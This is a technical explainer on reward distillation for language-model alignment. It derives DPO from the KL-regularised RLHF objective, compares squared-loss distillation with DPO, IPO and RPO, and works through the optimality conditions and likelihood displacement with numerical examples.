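# Reward distillation: aligning language models with reward differences instead of preference labels

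## From human comparisons to Direct Preference Optimization

Reward distillation trains a language model on human preferences using a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. Training adjusts the language model until its probabilities for two responses imply the same difference in score that the reward model gives. The method builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 technique that learns from people's choices alone, without a separate reward model. Both methods start from comparisons between responses and share nearly all of their algebra.

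### What a comparison leaves out

In one comparison, the prompt asks for some common data structures. One answer describes arrays, linked lists and stacks, and the other is only the text "#NAME?". An annotator picks the first answer, and the training file gains one line containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

This pair comes from the dataset in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), for which annotators were also asked how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The figure was 6.34 for this pair, but only 0.13 for a pair about the meaning of "nuclear family", where both answers were accurate and the preferred one was just more formal and informative. If the dataset recorded only which answer was preferred, each pair would count as one win, and an algorithm trained on it alone could not distinguish the large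 improvement from the small one.

A bare choice also doesn't show how sure the labeler was. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Two labelers agreed on the same pair 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic's interface let people mark how strong a preference was, but the researchers dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others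 "as binary and of equal weight".

Annotators often record how much better one response is than the other, but the training procedure ignores this information. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the underlying statistical model, which represents only a winner and a loser. Engineers have worked around the problem with hand-chosen numbers. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers tried subtracting a fixed margin from the difference in scores during training, from 3 points for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object to this because nobody derived the margins from an account of how people assign grades.

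### From choices to scores

The statistical model in question is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and serves equally well for chess players and wines. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

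The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The reward gap, g, is the difference in scores. A gap of 0 gives y₁ an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Equivalently, g is the logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins. Adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no gap and therefore no prediction, a property that DPO depends on.

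Nobody observes these scores, so researchers fit a reward model to estimate them. The usual recipe takes a language model and adds a final layer that outputs one number in place of a next word. Training then looks for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

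−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss, then shifted all the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The shift doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between scores.

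Yes-or-no labels can produce graded scores because the fitted gap between two scores depends on how often people prefer one kind of answer to the other. The gap is wide when they nearly always pick the same kind and narrow when they split. These gaps predict choices fairly well. The Anthropic team compared the gap between two scores with how often the higher-scoring response had won, and for a reward model trained on helpfulness data the results lay very close to the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

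Whitfill and Slocum have a good objection to also treating the gap as a measure of how much better an answer is. Suppose two answers differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake, and in a second pair one answer gives sound medical advice while the other gives dangerous advice. People will choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements the same gap, though the medical one matters far more. Another difficulty is that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one answer to the other. A reward model has to infer that frequency from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

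Whitfill and Slocum also tested the point on held-out pairs. Reward differences learned from stated payments predicted what annotators said they would pay with a mean squared error 55.92% smaller than differences learned from choices through Bradley–Terry. Part of that advantage is built in, because the payment model was trained on the quantity that the test measured. The conceptual objection doesn't depend on the experiment. A reward gap learned from choices measures how reliably people would pick one answer over another, and it measures how much better that answer is only to the extent that the two are correlated.

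### Raising the reward without drifting away

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard pipeline for using reward scores to change how a language model writes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) divides it into three stages: fine-tuning the language model on good example answers, training a reward model on comparisons, and then optimising the language model against that reward model. In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Its actions are the next pieces of text. The policy, written π, gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x.

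Alongside the policy sits a frozen copy of the starting point, the reference model, π_ref. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe the usual choice: the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, which is also where the policy begins. The policy should then maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is estimated by sampling many responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this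 divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores may mean little on other text. In their runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the same reward model throughout, the trained policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 3.8 at β = 0.10, 9.4 at β = 0.07, and 19.0 at β = 0.05, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

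RLHF usually optimizes this objective by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) slightly adjusts the policy's probabilities to favor higher-scoring responses. But the objective also has an exact solution that can be written as a one-line formula.

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y.

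Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) credit earlier work for the formula and give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the policy's average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives log(π / (π_ref exp(r/β))). The denominator does not sum to 1, so it is divided by Z(x) to give the distribution π*, and log Z(x) is subtracted to compensate. The average is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

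For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. With β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and B's stays at 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives an optimal policy that produces A about 65% of the time. With β = 1, it produces A only about 40% of the time, so B is still more likely despite its lower score. With β = 0.1, it produces A almost always.

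### The cancellation that gives DPO

The exact solution is of little direct use, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could possibly write and even estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues got around the obstacle by reading the formula in the other direction. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. It adds the same amount to the score of every response, and Bradley–Terry takes no notice of such additions. Subtract the reward of y₂ from the reward of y₁ and β log Z(x) disappears:

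r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = βΔ, where Δ = log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

The log-ratio margin Δ measures how much the odds between the two responses change from the reference model to the policy. In the toy case with β = 0.5, the odds of A against B are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, under the reference model and about 1.85 under the optimal policy. They grow by a factor of 7.39, whose logarithm is 2. Multiplying by β gives 1, which is the original reward gap. The calculation does not require Z(x).

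This argument doesn't require an existing reward model. Any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce is the optimum for some reward function, and its Δ can be computed from four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The product βΔ is called the implicit reward gap because it is the difference in reward implied by the policy's probabilities.

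Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in terms of a policy loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, so they are interchangeable. Under those assumptions, each family of interchangeable rewards has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref).

The last step is to train the policy as though it were the reward model. Maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry called for minimising −log σ of the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Put the implicit gap in its place, with y_w as the first response and y_l as the second, and the result is the DPO loss:

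−log σ(βΔ), averaged over the dataset

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−βΔ), the probability under the policy's implicit rewards that the rejected response is preferred, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly change it more than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting and found that it could make the language model degenerate. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term but, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, enters the loss through the reference model.

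DPO requires considerably less machinery than PPO. To train with PPO, Stiennon and colleagues ran a policy, a reward model and a value network (which predicts future reward and steadies the updates), all of the same size, along with the frozen supervised model. The policy wrote a million summaries during training. DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed file of comparisons. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) also cite as advantages that DPO needs no separate reward model and uses ordinary supervised training on existing data. Someone must still have generated and labelled the responses. Ideally, the responses come from the reference model. Where that model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

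DPO is simpler than PPO, and its output was not obviously worse in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Larger projects soon adopted DPO, including Llama 3 and OLMo, according to Fisch and colleagues.

The "distillation" in reward distillation comes from knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), these outputs are soft targets, which give a probability for each possible answer, whereas an ordinary label gives only the correct answer.

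## Matching reward differences, and how this departs from DPO

In reward distillation, the reward model is the teacher, the policy is the student, and the soft target is the reward gap g between two responses. The best policy under the KL penalty has an implicit reward gap βΔ equal to g on every pair. DPO uses this equality to do without a reward model, while reward distillation keeps the reward model and trains the policy to make βΔ match g.

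### The squared loss and its origins

For a pair of responses with reward gap g, the loss is

(g − βΔ)²

and training minimises its average over all pairs. A policy that still equals the reference model has Δ = 0 and a loss of g². The loss reaches zero when the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of exactly exp(g/β).

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both g and Δ and leaves the square unchanged, so the formula doesn't need a human label saying which response is better. Any two responses that the reward model can score will do, and Fisch and colleagues point out that the supply of such pairs is potentially unlimited. The reward model doesn't change while the policy trains, so it can score all the responses once, beforehand, and the training code stays almost the same as for DPO. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because it isn't needed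 after training. In DPO the implicit reward model is the policy itself, so the two are always the same size.

Three groups published this loss in 2024, each with a different objection to existing methods. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) were first, in February, with *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. They objected to training on order alone. Because human comparisons are expensive, many teams already had a reward model score a batch of generated answers, then ranked the answers by score and trained on the ranking without the scores. Suppose three answers score 2.0, 0.1 and 0.0. A loss that depends only on order can leave the middle answer's probability closer to the best answer's than to the worst's, even though the bottom two scores are nearly equal. Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the substitution step in DPO, which eliminates the reward along with the normalising sum Z(x). Subtracting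 one response's equation from the other's removes only Z(x) and keeps the rewards.

Their version also divides g by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for sampled responses to that prompt, to keep training stable when scores vary a lot on some prompts and little on others. They show that this amounts to using a different β for each prompt, with a weaker penalty where all the candidates score about the same. A gap of 0.1 on a prompt where scores typically vary by 0.1 then gets the same target as a gap of 2 on a prompt where they vary by 2, so some of the information the method was meant to save is lost, at least between prompts.

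Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, wanted a simpler replacement for PPO. Their loss is the same squared difference, but with the current policy in place of the fixed reference model and 1/η in place of β, where η is a step size. They then repeat the regression on new responses. Fisch and colleagues arrived at the loss in response to DPO's tendency to produce extreme margins. They call it reward model distillation and credit both other groups with the same objective. In their distilled DPO (d-DPO), the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that the policy then trains on.

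### What the equivalence proof requires

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimising the squared loss also maximises the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Their Theorem 1 holds for any β above zero, under four conditions:

1. The reference model gives every possible response some probability.
2. The training pairs cover every prompt that the objective covers and, for each prompt, every possible pair of responses.
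3. The minimisation runs over all possible policies, including those that no particular network can represent.
4. The reward is deterministic, and finite for every response.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective has βΔ = g on every pair, so its loss is zero. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so its probability ratio between any two responses is the same as the exact solution's. Since probabilities sum to 1, equal ratios imply equal probabilities. The proof does not assume Bradley–Terry, and the scores can come from any function that returns a number.

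The condition on the reference model is barely restrictive, since a language model's output layer gives every possible next token a positive probability. A reward model that outputs one number satisfies the condition on rewards too, but the policy is then optimal only for that model's scores, which may be wrong. Real networks break the third condition to some degree, because they compute all their probabilities from shared weights and can't set each one freely.

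No real dataset meets the coverage condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, while a typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the proof works if the pairs link all the responses directly or indirectly, but even that requires every response to appear at least once.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a small example of what goes wrong. The reference model gives equal probability to three possible responses, but the training pairs contain only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives to the third. They analysed a different squared loss, but the argument applies to any loss that depends only on the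 difference between two responses. In a language model, the probability of the third response depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A loss with a target and a loss without one

Write m for the implicit reward gap βΔ. For any one pair, the squared loss and the DPO loss change the network's weights along the same line, the one that alters Δ. They differ in the number that multiplies this change, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to m:

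- squared loss: −2(g − m)
- DPO with one label: −σ(−m)

Training increases the margin m when the derivative of the loss with respect to m is negative, and decreases it when the derivative is positive. The derivative of the squared loss is negative when m is below g, zero when they are equal, and positive when m is above g, so training lowers m if it overshoots g. DPO's derivative moves toward zero as m grows but is always negative, so DPO keeps increasing the margin.

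Suppose the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry, people would choose the first answer about 62% of the time. The target log-ratio margin is Δ = 0.5/0.1 = 5, so if the reference model made the two answers equally likely, the trained policy should favour the first by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A mild preference produces such lopsided odds because a small β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β = 1, the odds would be about 1.6 to 1.

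DPO can reach the same margin if the dataset contains many labels for this pair and 62% of them favor the first answer. The labels for the second answer then pull the margin back down, and the average derivative is σ(m) − 0.62, which is zero at m = 0.5. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted gap equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite if the preference is certain. A single label has the same effect on the loss as a certain preference. The table compares the derivatives at several margins, assuming the two answers are equally likely under the reference model.

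| m | Odds of first answer over second | Squared loss | DPO, many labels (62% for first) | DPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | −1.00 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 148 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 22,000 to 1 | +1.00 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 485 million to 1 | +3.00 | +0.26 | −0.12 |

The methods therefore differ more because of their labels than because one uses a squared loss and the other a logistic loss. Collecting a few more labels per pair doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. Three labelers judging such a pair would all agree about 52% of the time, and in those cases the best margin under DPO would again be infinite. Distillation avoids this only if the reward model gives the pair a sensible finite gap.

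### Policies that are optimal under DPO

Fisch and colleagues generalize the result that the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Suppose that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response, so that training can change each margin independently. The loss on a pair then approaches zero only as its margin grows without limit, so every optimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins for any positive β. Changing β can affect how quickly training moves toward infinite margins, but it does not make the optimal margins finite.

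An infinite margin requires the rejected answer to have zero probability, but it doesn't require the preferred answer to be likely. A corollary shows that the optimal policies are exactly those that put all of their probability on responses that are never rejected in any pair, and give each preferred response a probability above zero. These include policies that nearly always produce a preferred answer, but also policies that give each preferred answer one chance in a billion and put the rest of the probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

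The result can also occur when pairs share responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies over three possible responses, a, b and c, using labels in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, so each response appeared in two pairs. DPO still converged on always producing a, at every penalty strength they tried.

Contradictions between labels keep the margins finite. If the last label had been c over a, the three margins would have to sum to zero, and DPO's optimum would set them all to zero. Two opposite labels on the same pair also give a finite optimum. A prompt with two responses and one label cannot contain either kind of contradiction, even where people disagree. In the summarization project described earlier, two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs, so a second label would have contradicted the first more than a quarter of the time.

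Giving every response its own parameter is a bigger idealisation, because in a real network widening one margin changes others. Fisch and colleagues reply that policies have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer pairs, each with one or at most a few labels. That is a reasonable argument that a large network could widen all the margins at once. Training could still end at a good policy, though, because the corollary only describes which policies are optimal, and some of those are good.

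The paper uses a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores word order, to show how training could reach a bad policy. Take a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at first, with "the cat sat" preferred to "the cat ran". Each sentence starts with a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. The two sentences share "the" and "cat", so DPO raises the weight of "sat" and lowers the weight of "ran". The probability of "the cat sat" initially rises to about 2%. But the four words' probabilities must sum to 1, so as "sat" becomes more likely, "the" and "cat" become less likely. By the time the log-ratio margin reaches 6, "the cat sat" is down to 0.2% and "sat sat sat" has 75%. The general result is that an upper bound on the preferred text's probability falls at every step, and probability moves to texts made only of the word whose count in the preferred answer most exceeds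 its count in the other answer. The decline is faster when the two answers are similar.

Experiments have found the same symptom in real language models, which do use word order. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, known as likelihood displacement or probability displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), recent studies also connect it with pairs whose two responses are similar by model-dependent measures, and removing such pairs can work better than adding ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the loss. This fits the bag-of-words result, though a toy model can't establish that large networks fail for the same reason.

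A practical objection is that training stops before the margin becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran 18,000 optimisation steps on a handful of labels, so their experiment shows what DPO tends toward, not where a normal training run would finish. The margin also grows slowly. If the margin m were a free parameter that changed at a rate equal to DPO's derivative, it would pass 1 after 2.7 units of time, 2 after 8.4, and 5 only after 152.

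Slow growth in m doesn't help much when β is small, because at β = 0.1 an m of 2 already means odds of hundreds of millions to one. Early stopping also applies to the whole dataset at once, and Fisch and colleagues point out that stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses may be too early for pairs that differ more. The infinite optimum is best understood as the direction in which training pushes m. Early stopping puts a single crude limit on how far m goes, while reward gaps give each pair its own stopping point.

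### What a matched gap leaves undetermined

Distillation makes the target margin finite, but both answers can still lose probability. In the earlier example, where g = 0.5 and β = 0.1, suppose that the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.1. A policy that raises the preferred answer to 0.148 and lowers the other to 0.001 matches the gap, so its squared loss is zero. A policy that lowers them to 0.00148 and 0.00001 keeps the same ratio of 148 to 1, so its loss is also zero, even though the preferred answer has lost nearly all its probability.

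Fisch and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, distillation leaves the rejected answer with a positive probability, a result they call comforting. But the proof takes the preferred answer's probability as given, and the loss doesn't determine that probability. The problem also appears in training. In the four-word model above, the squared loss changes the weights along the same path as DPO and stops at Δ = 5. By then "the cat sat" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.4%, and "sat sat sat" has reached 62%. With β = 1, the target is only Δ = 0.5, and "the cat sat" finishes at 1.9%, slightly above where it started. So β affects where training ends in distillation, but it can't in DPO with one label per pair.

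The paper's language-model experiments support the same conclusion. Its pessimistic variants add a KL penalty, which reduced the fall in probability for both preferred and rejected responses, under distilled DPO as well as ordinary DPO. This implies that matching reward differences alone had not prevented the fall.

Pipano and colleagues explain why the KL penalty built into DPO gives so little protection. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so text outside the dataset can gain probability without being penalized. The optimum of this weaker objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability if at least one response outside the dataset scores as high as those inside it. Such a response is likely to exist when the dataset holds two responses out of an enormous number. Their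 proof concerns losses that use preference labels, but distillation shares its crucial step, which is subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the related observation that two policies can improve the same DPO objective while moving probability to very different places.

A fall in probability is sometimes correct, however. In the example with g = 0.5, let the two answers score 0.5 and 0, and let the reference model divide the remaining 0.8 of its probability among other responses. If those responses all score 0, the exact RLHF optimum produces the better answer about 94% of the time. If they all score 1, it produces that answer less than 0.1% of the time, because nearly everything else is better. The gap between the two answers is 0.5 in both cases, so a dataset containing only this pair isn't enough to tell whether a policy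 has correctly moved to better responses or drifted into nonsense, and probably no loss computed from this gap alone could separate the two.

### IPO and the constant gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had proposed a way to keep margins finite without a reward model. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. The 2 appears because each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. One order has a target of 1/τ and the other has a target of 0, and the best compromise is halfway between them. With τ = 0.1 the target is Δ = 5, the same as in the example with g = 0.5. In IPO, however, every pair has this target. The answer about data structures that beat "#NAME?" and the slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" would both have to gain odds of 148 to 1, although annotators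 valued the first improvement far more highly. Fisch and colleagues accordingly describe IPO as a special case of distillation in which the reward is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other.

A constant target is enough to restore the penalty's effect. When a policy has two possible answers and people always choose the first, DPO's optimum produces the first answer every time, regardless of the penalty. Starting from equal odds, IPO's optimum produces it 99.3% of the time with τ = 0.1, 62% with τ = 1 and 51% with τ = 10. IPO also gives graded margins when labels disagree. If 62% of many labels favour the first answer, the best margin at τ = 0.1 is about 1.2, or odds of 3.4 to 1. In general, given enough data, IPO's margins are proportional to differences in win rate, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Distillation and DPO with many labels use log-odds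 instead, so they reach odds of 148 to 1 for the same pair.

Both IPO and distillation set a target for the change from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can meet its IPO target and still be more likely to produce the rejected answer, if the reference model favours that answer strongly enough. For instance, if the rejected answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a margin of 5 leaves it nearly 7 times as likely. The same can happen in distillation, whatever the reward gap.

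The constant target causes a more particular difficulty when comparisons overlap. Suppose there are three responses, with y₃ better than y₂ and y₂ better than y₁, and the reference model makes them equally likely. If the dataset contains only those two comparisons, IPO at τ = 0.1 can match both targets exactly. Each neighbouring pair is 5 apart, so the spread between best and worst is 10. Now add the comparison that the other two imply, that y₃ is better than y₁. Its target is also 5, but the existing spread is 10, and no set of margins can satisfy all three targets. If the neighbouring margins are both γ, IPO minimises

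2(γ − 5)² + (2γ − 5)²

and the minimum is at γ = 10/3. The spread shrinks from 10 to 6.7, and the odds of the best response against the worst drop from about 22,000 to 1 to about 790 to 1. Fisch and colleagues prove the same for any longer chain in which every implied comparison is added. They object that evidence for y₃ over y₁ ought to increase confidence that y₃ is better, and in IPO it brings the two closer together.

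IPO's behaviour is partly defensible, because by its own standard of win rates the full dataset gives the right answer and the incomplete one exaggerates the spread. If we draw all three responses equally often, and count a response as winning half the time against itself, their win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. Adjacent responses differ by 1/3, and dividing by τ gives 10/3, exactly the margin that IPO reaches with all three comparisons. Even so, the result depends heavily on which comparisons someone happened to collect, and the third one added no information about the ranking.

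Gaps from a reward model don't create this conflict. If the three responses score 0, 0.5 and 1, the neighbouring gaps are 0.5 each and the gap between best and worst is 1. At β = 0.1 the targets are 5, 5 and 10. The third is the sum of the first two, so adding that comparison changes nothing. This works for any scores, because (r₃ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₁) is always r₃ − r₁. Wills and colleagues state the rule for a triangle of responses, where the gaps from y₁ to y₂, from y₂ to y₃ and from y₃ back to y₁ must add up to zero, which is impossible for three equal, nonzero targets in a consistent ranking. They also prove the converse, that any set of gaps with this property comes from some assignment of scores.

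People's preferences may not fit any set of scores. If they choose A over B 62% of the time and B over C 62% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that they choose A over C 73% of the time. Suppose the real figure is 90%. The ranking is still consistent, but no three scores reproduce all three percentages under Bradley–Terry. A reward model fitted to these labels can only approximate them, and the policy learns reward differences that are consistent with each other but partly misstate what people prefer. DPO has the same limitation, since its implicit rewards are scores too. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network can reduce the error from approximating the best available scores, but not the error from using scores at all.

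## Squared errors, soft labels and separate reward heads

The squared loss measures how far the policy's implicit reward gap is from the reward model's gap. Other methods change the measure, the target, or the part of the network that has to match it. The choice of measure matters because real policies don't match every gap exactly, and it affects which errors training corrects quickly and which it barely corrects. If a policy could match every gap, the choice wouldn't matter, because the equivalence proof by Fisch and colleagues holds for any measure that is smallest only when the two gaps are equal.

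### A target and a distance

Sun and colleagues separate the target from the measure of error in a framework called Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). It generalises a loss that NVIDIA used in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B chat model. Every loss in the framework has the form

D[βΔ ‖ ηg]

where D is a measure of distance, βΔ is the policy's implicit reward gap, g is the reward model's gap, and η is a positive factor that rescales the reward model's scores. (REBEL uses the same letter for a step size, which is a different thing.) Sun and colleagues consider two distances. One is the squared difference. The other turns both gaps into probabilities with the logistic function and takes the KL divergence between σ(ηg) and σ(βΔ). They call this the backward KL, though many authors would call it forward because the teacher's distribution comes first.

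The table places several methods in this scheme, taking the labelled winner as the first response of each pair.

| Method | Distance | Target for βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL between probabilities | infinite |
| cDPO | KL between probabilities | log(c / (1 − c)) on every pair |
| IPO | squared difference | 1/2 on every pair |
| d-DPO | squared difference | g, different for each pair |
| NVIDIA's original RPO | KL between probabilities | ηg, different for each pair |

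Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that every label is correct with the same probability c. With c = 0.9, the target reward difference is about 2.2. With c = 0.62, it is 1/2, and cDPO has the same optimum as IPO on an isolated pair, although one loss is logistic and the other squared. DPO is the limit in which the label is certainly correct and the target is infinite. A squared error can't have an infinite target, so only the KL distance works with hard labels.

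The framework also fits some methods less well. To include SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, Sun and colleagues need a reference whose "probabilities" depend on response length, and they acknowledge that these don't form a valid distribution.

Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, derive REBEL in another way and use the derivation to relate reward distillation to other preference methods. The general idea of ratio matching is to compare probability ratios instead of rewards. The exact solution of the RLHF objective determines the ratio between any two responses:

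π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp(g/β)

A policy is optimal if all its ratios equal these. Comparing the ratios directly would be impractical, because they grow exponentially with the gap and pairs with large gaps would outweigh the rest, so the loss compares their logarithms. The log of the policy's ratio minus the log of the optimal ratio is Δ − g/β. Squaring this difference and multiplying by β² gives the distillation loss, (βΔ − g)². REBEL replaces the reference model with the current policy.

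### Squared error and soft labels

The KL distance is easiest to understand as a cross-entropy, the loss that an ordinary classifier minimises. With η = 1 and m for the implicit gap βΔ, the loss on one pair is

−σ(g) log σ(m) − σ(−g) log σ(−m)

The soft label σ(g) is the reward model's probability that the first response wins. This loss differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of the soft label, which the policy can't change. If the soft label is 1, the second term is zero and the DPO loss remains.

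Both losses have their minimum at m = g, but their derivatives with respect to m are quite different:

- squared error: −2(g − m)
- soft label: −(σ(g) − σ(m))

The gradient of the squared error with respect to the predicted reward difference grows in proportion to the error and has no limit. The corresponding gradient of the soft-label loss is a difference between two probabilities, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

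| Reward gap g | Implicit gap m | Squared error | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | +6 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 8 | +6 | +0.006 |
| 20 | 2 | −36 | −0.12 |

In the second and fourth rows, the policy has overshot the target gap by 3. The squared loss corrects both overshoots equally strongly. The soft-label loss corrects the overshoot on the mild pair about 55 times as strongly as the one on the confident pair, where it barely limits how large the gap can grow. This is because the soft-label loss depends on the gaps only through the chances of winning they imply, and on the confident pair these are almost the same, at 99.3% for the target gap of 5 and 99.97% for the policy's gap of 8.

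The last row shows the opposite risk. Suppose that the true gap is 2 but the reward model gives 20, perhaps because it overrates some odd feature of the response. The squared loss still pushes the margin up hard after the policy has reached the correct value. At the start of training, the gradient from this pair is 40 times as large as that from a pair with a gap of 0.5, compared with about 4 times under soft labels. With soft labels the optimum is still at m = 20, but the margin approaches it so slowly that a normal training run would probably stop well short.

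The difference in speed also applies when the reward model is right. If m were a free parameter that changed at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss, the squared loss would cover 90% of the distance to any target in about 1.15 units of time. The soft-label loss would need about 10 units for a target of 0.5 and 144 for a target of 5. A higher learning rate would speed up both pairs, but the pair with the target of 5 would still take about 15 times as long.

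The difference between a reward gap of 5 and one of 8 barely matters if the gap is only used to predict choices. Reward models fitted to comparisons also can't estimate that difference well. A gap of 5 implies that the lower-reward response wins about one in 150 comparisons, and a gap of 8 implies about one in 3,000, but few datasets contain enough similar pairs to tell these rates apart. This is a good reason not to take the exact size of a large gap seriously.

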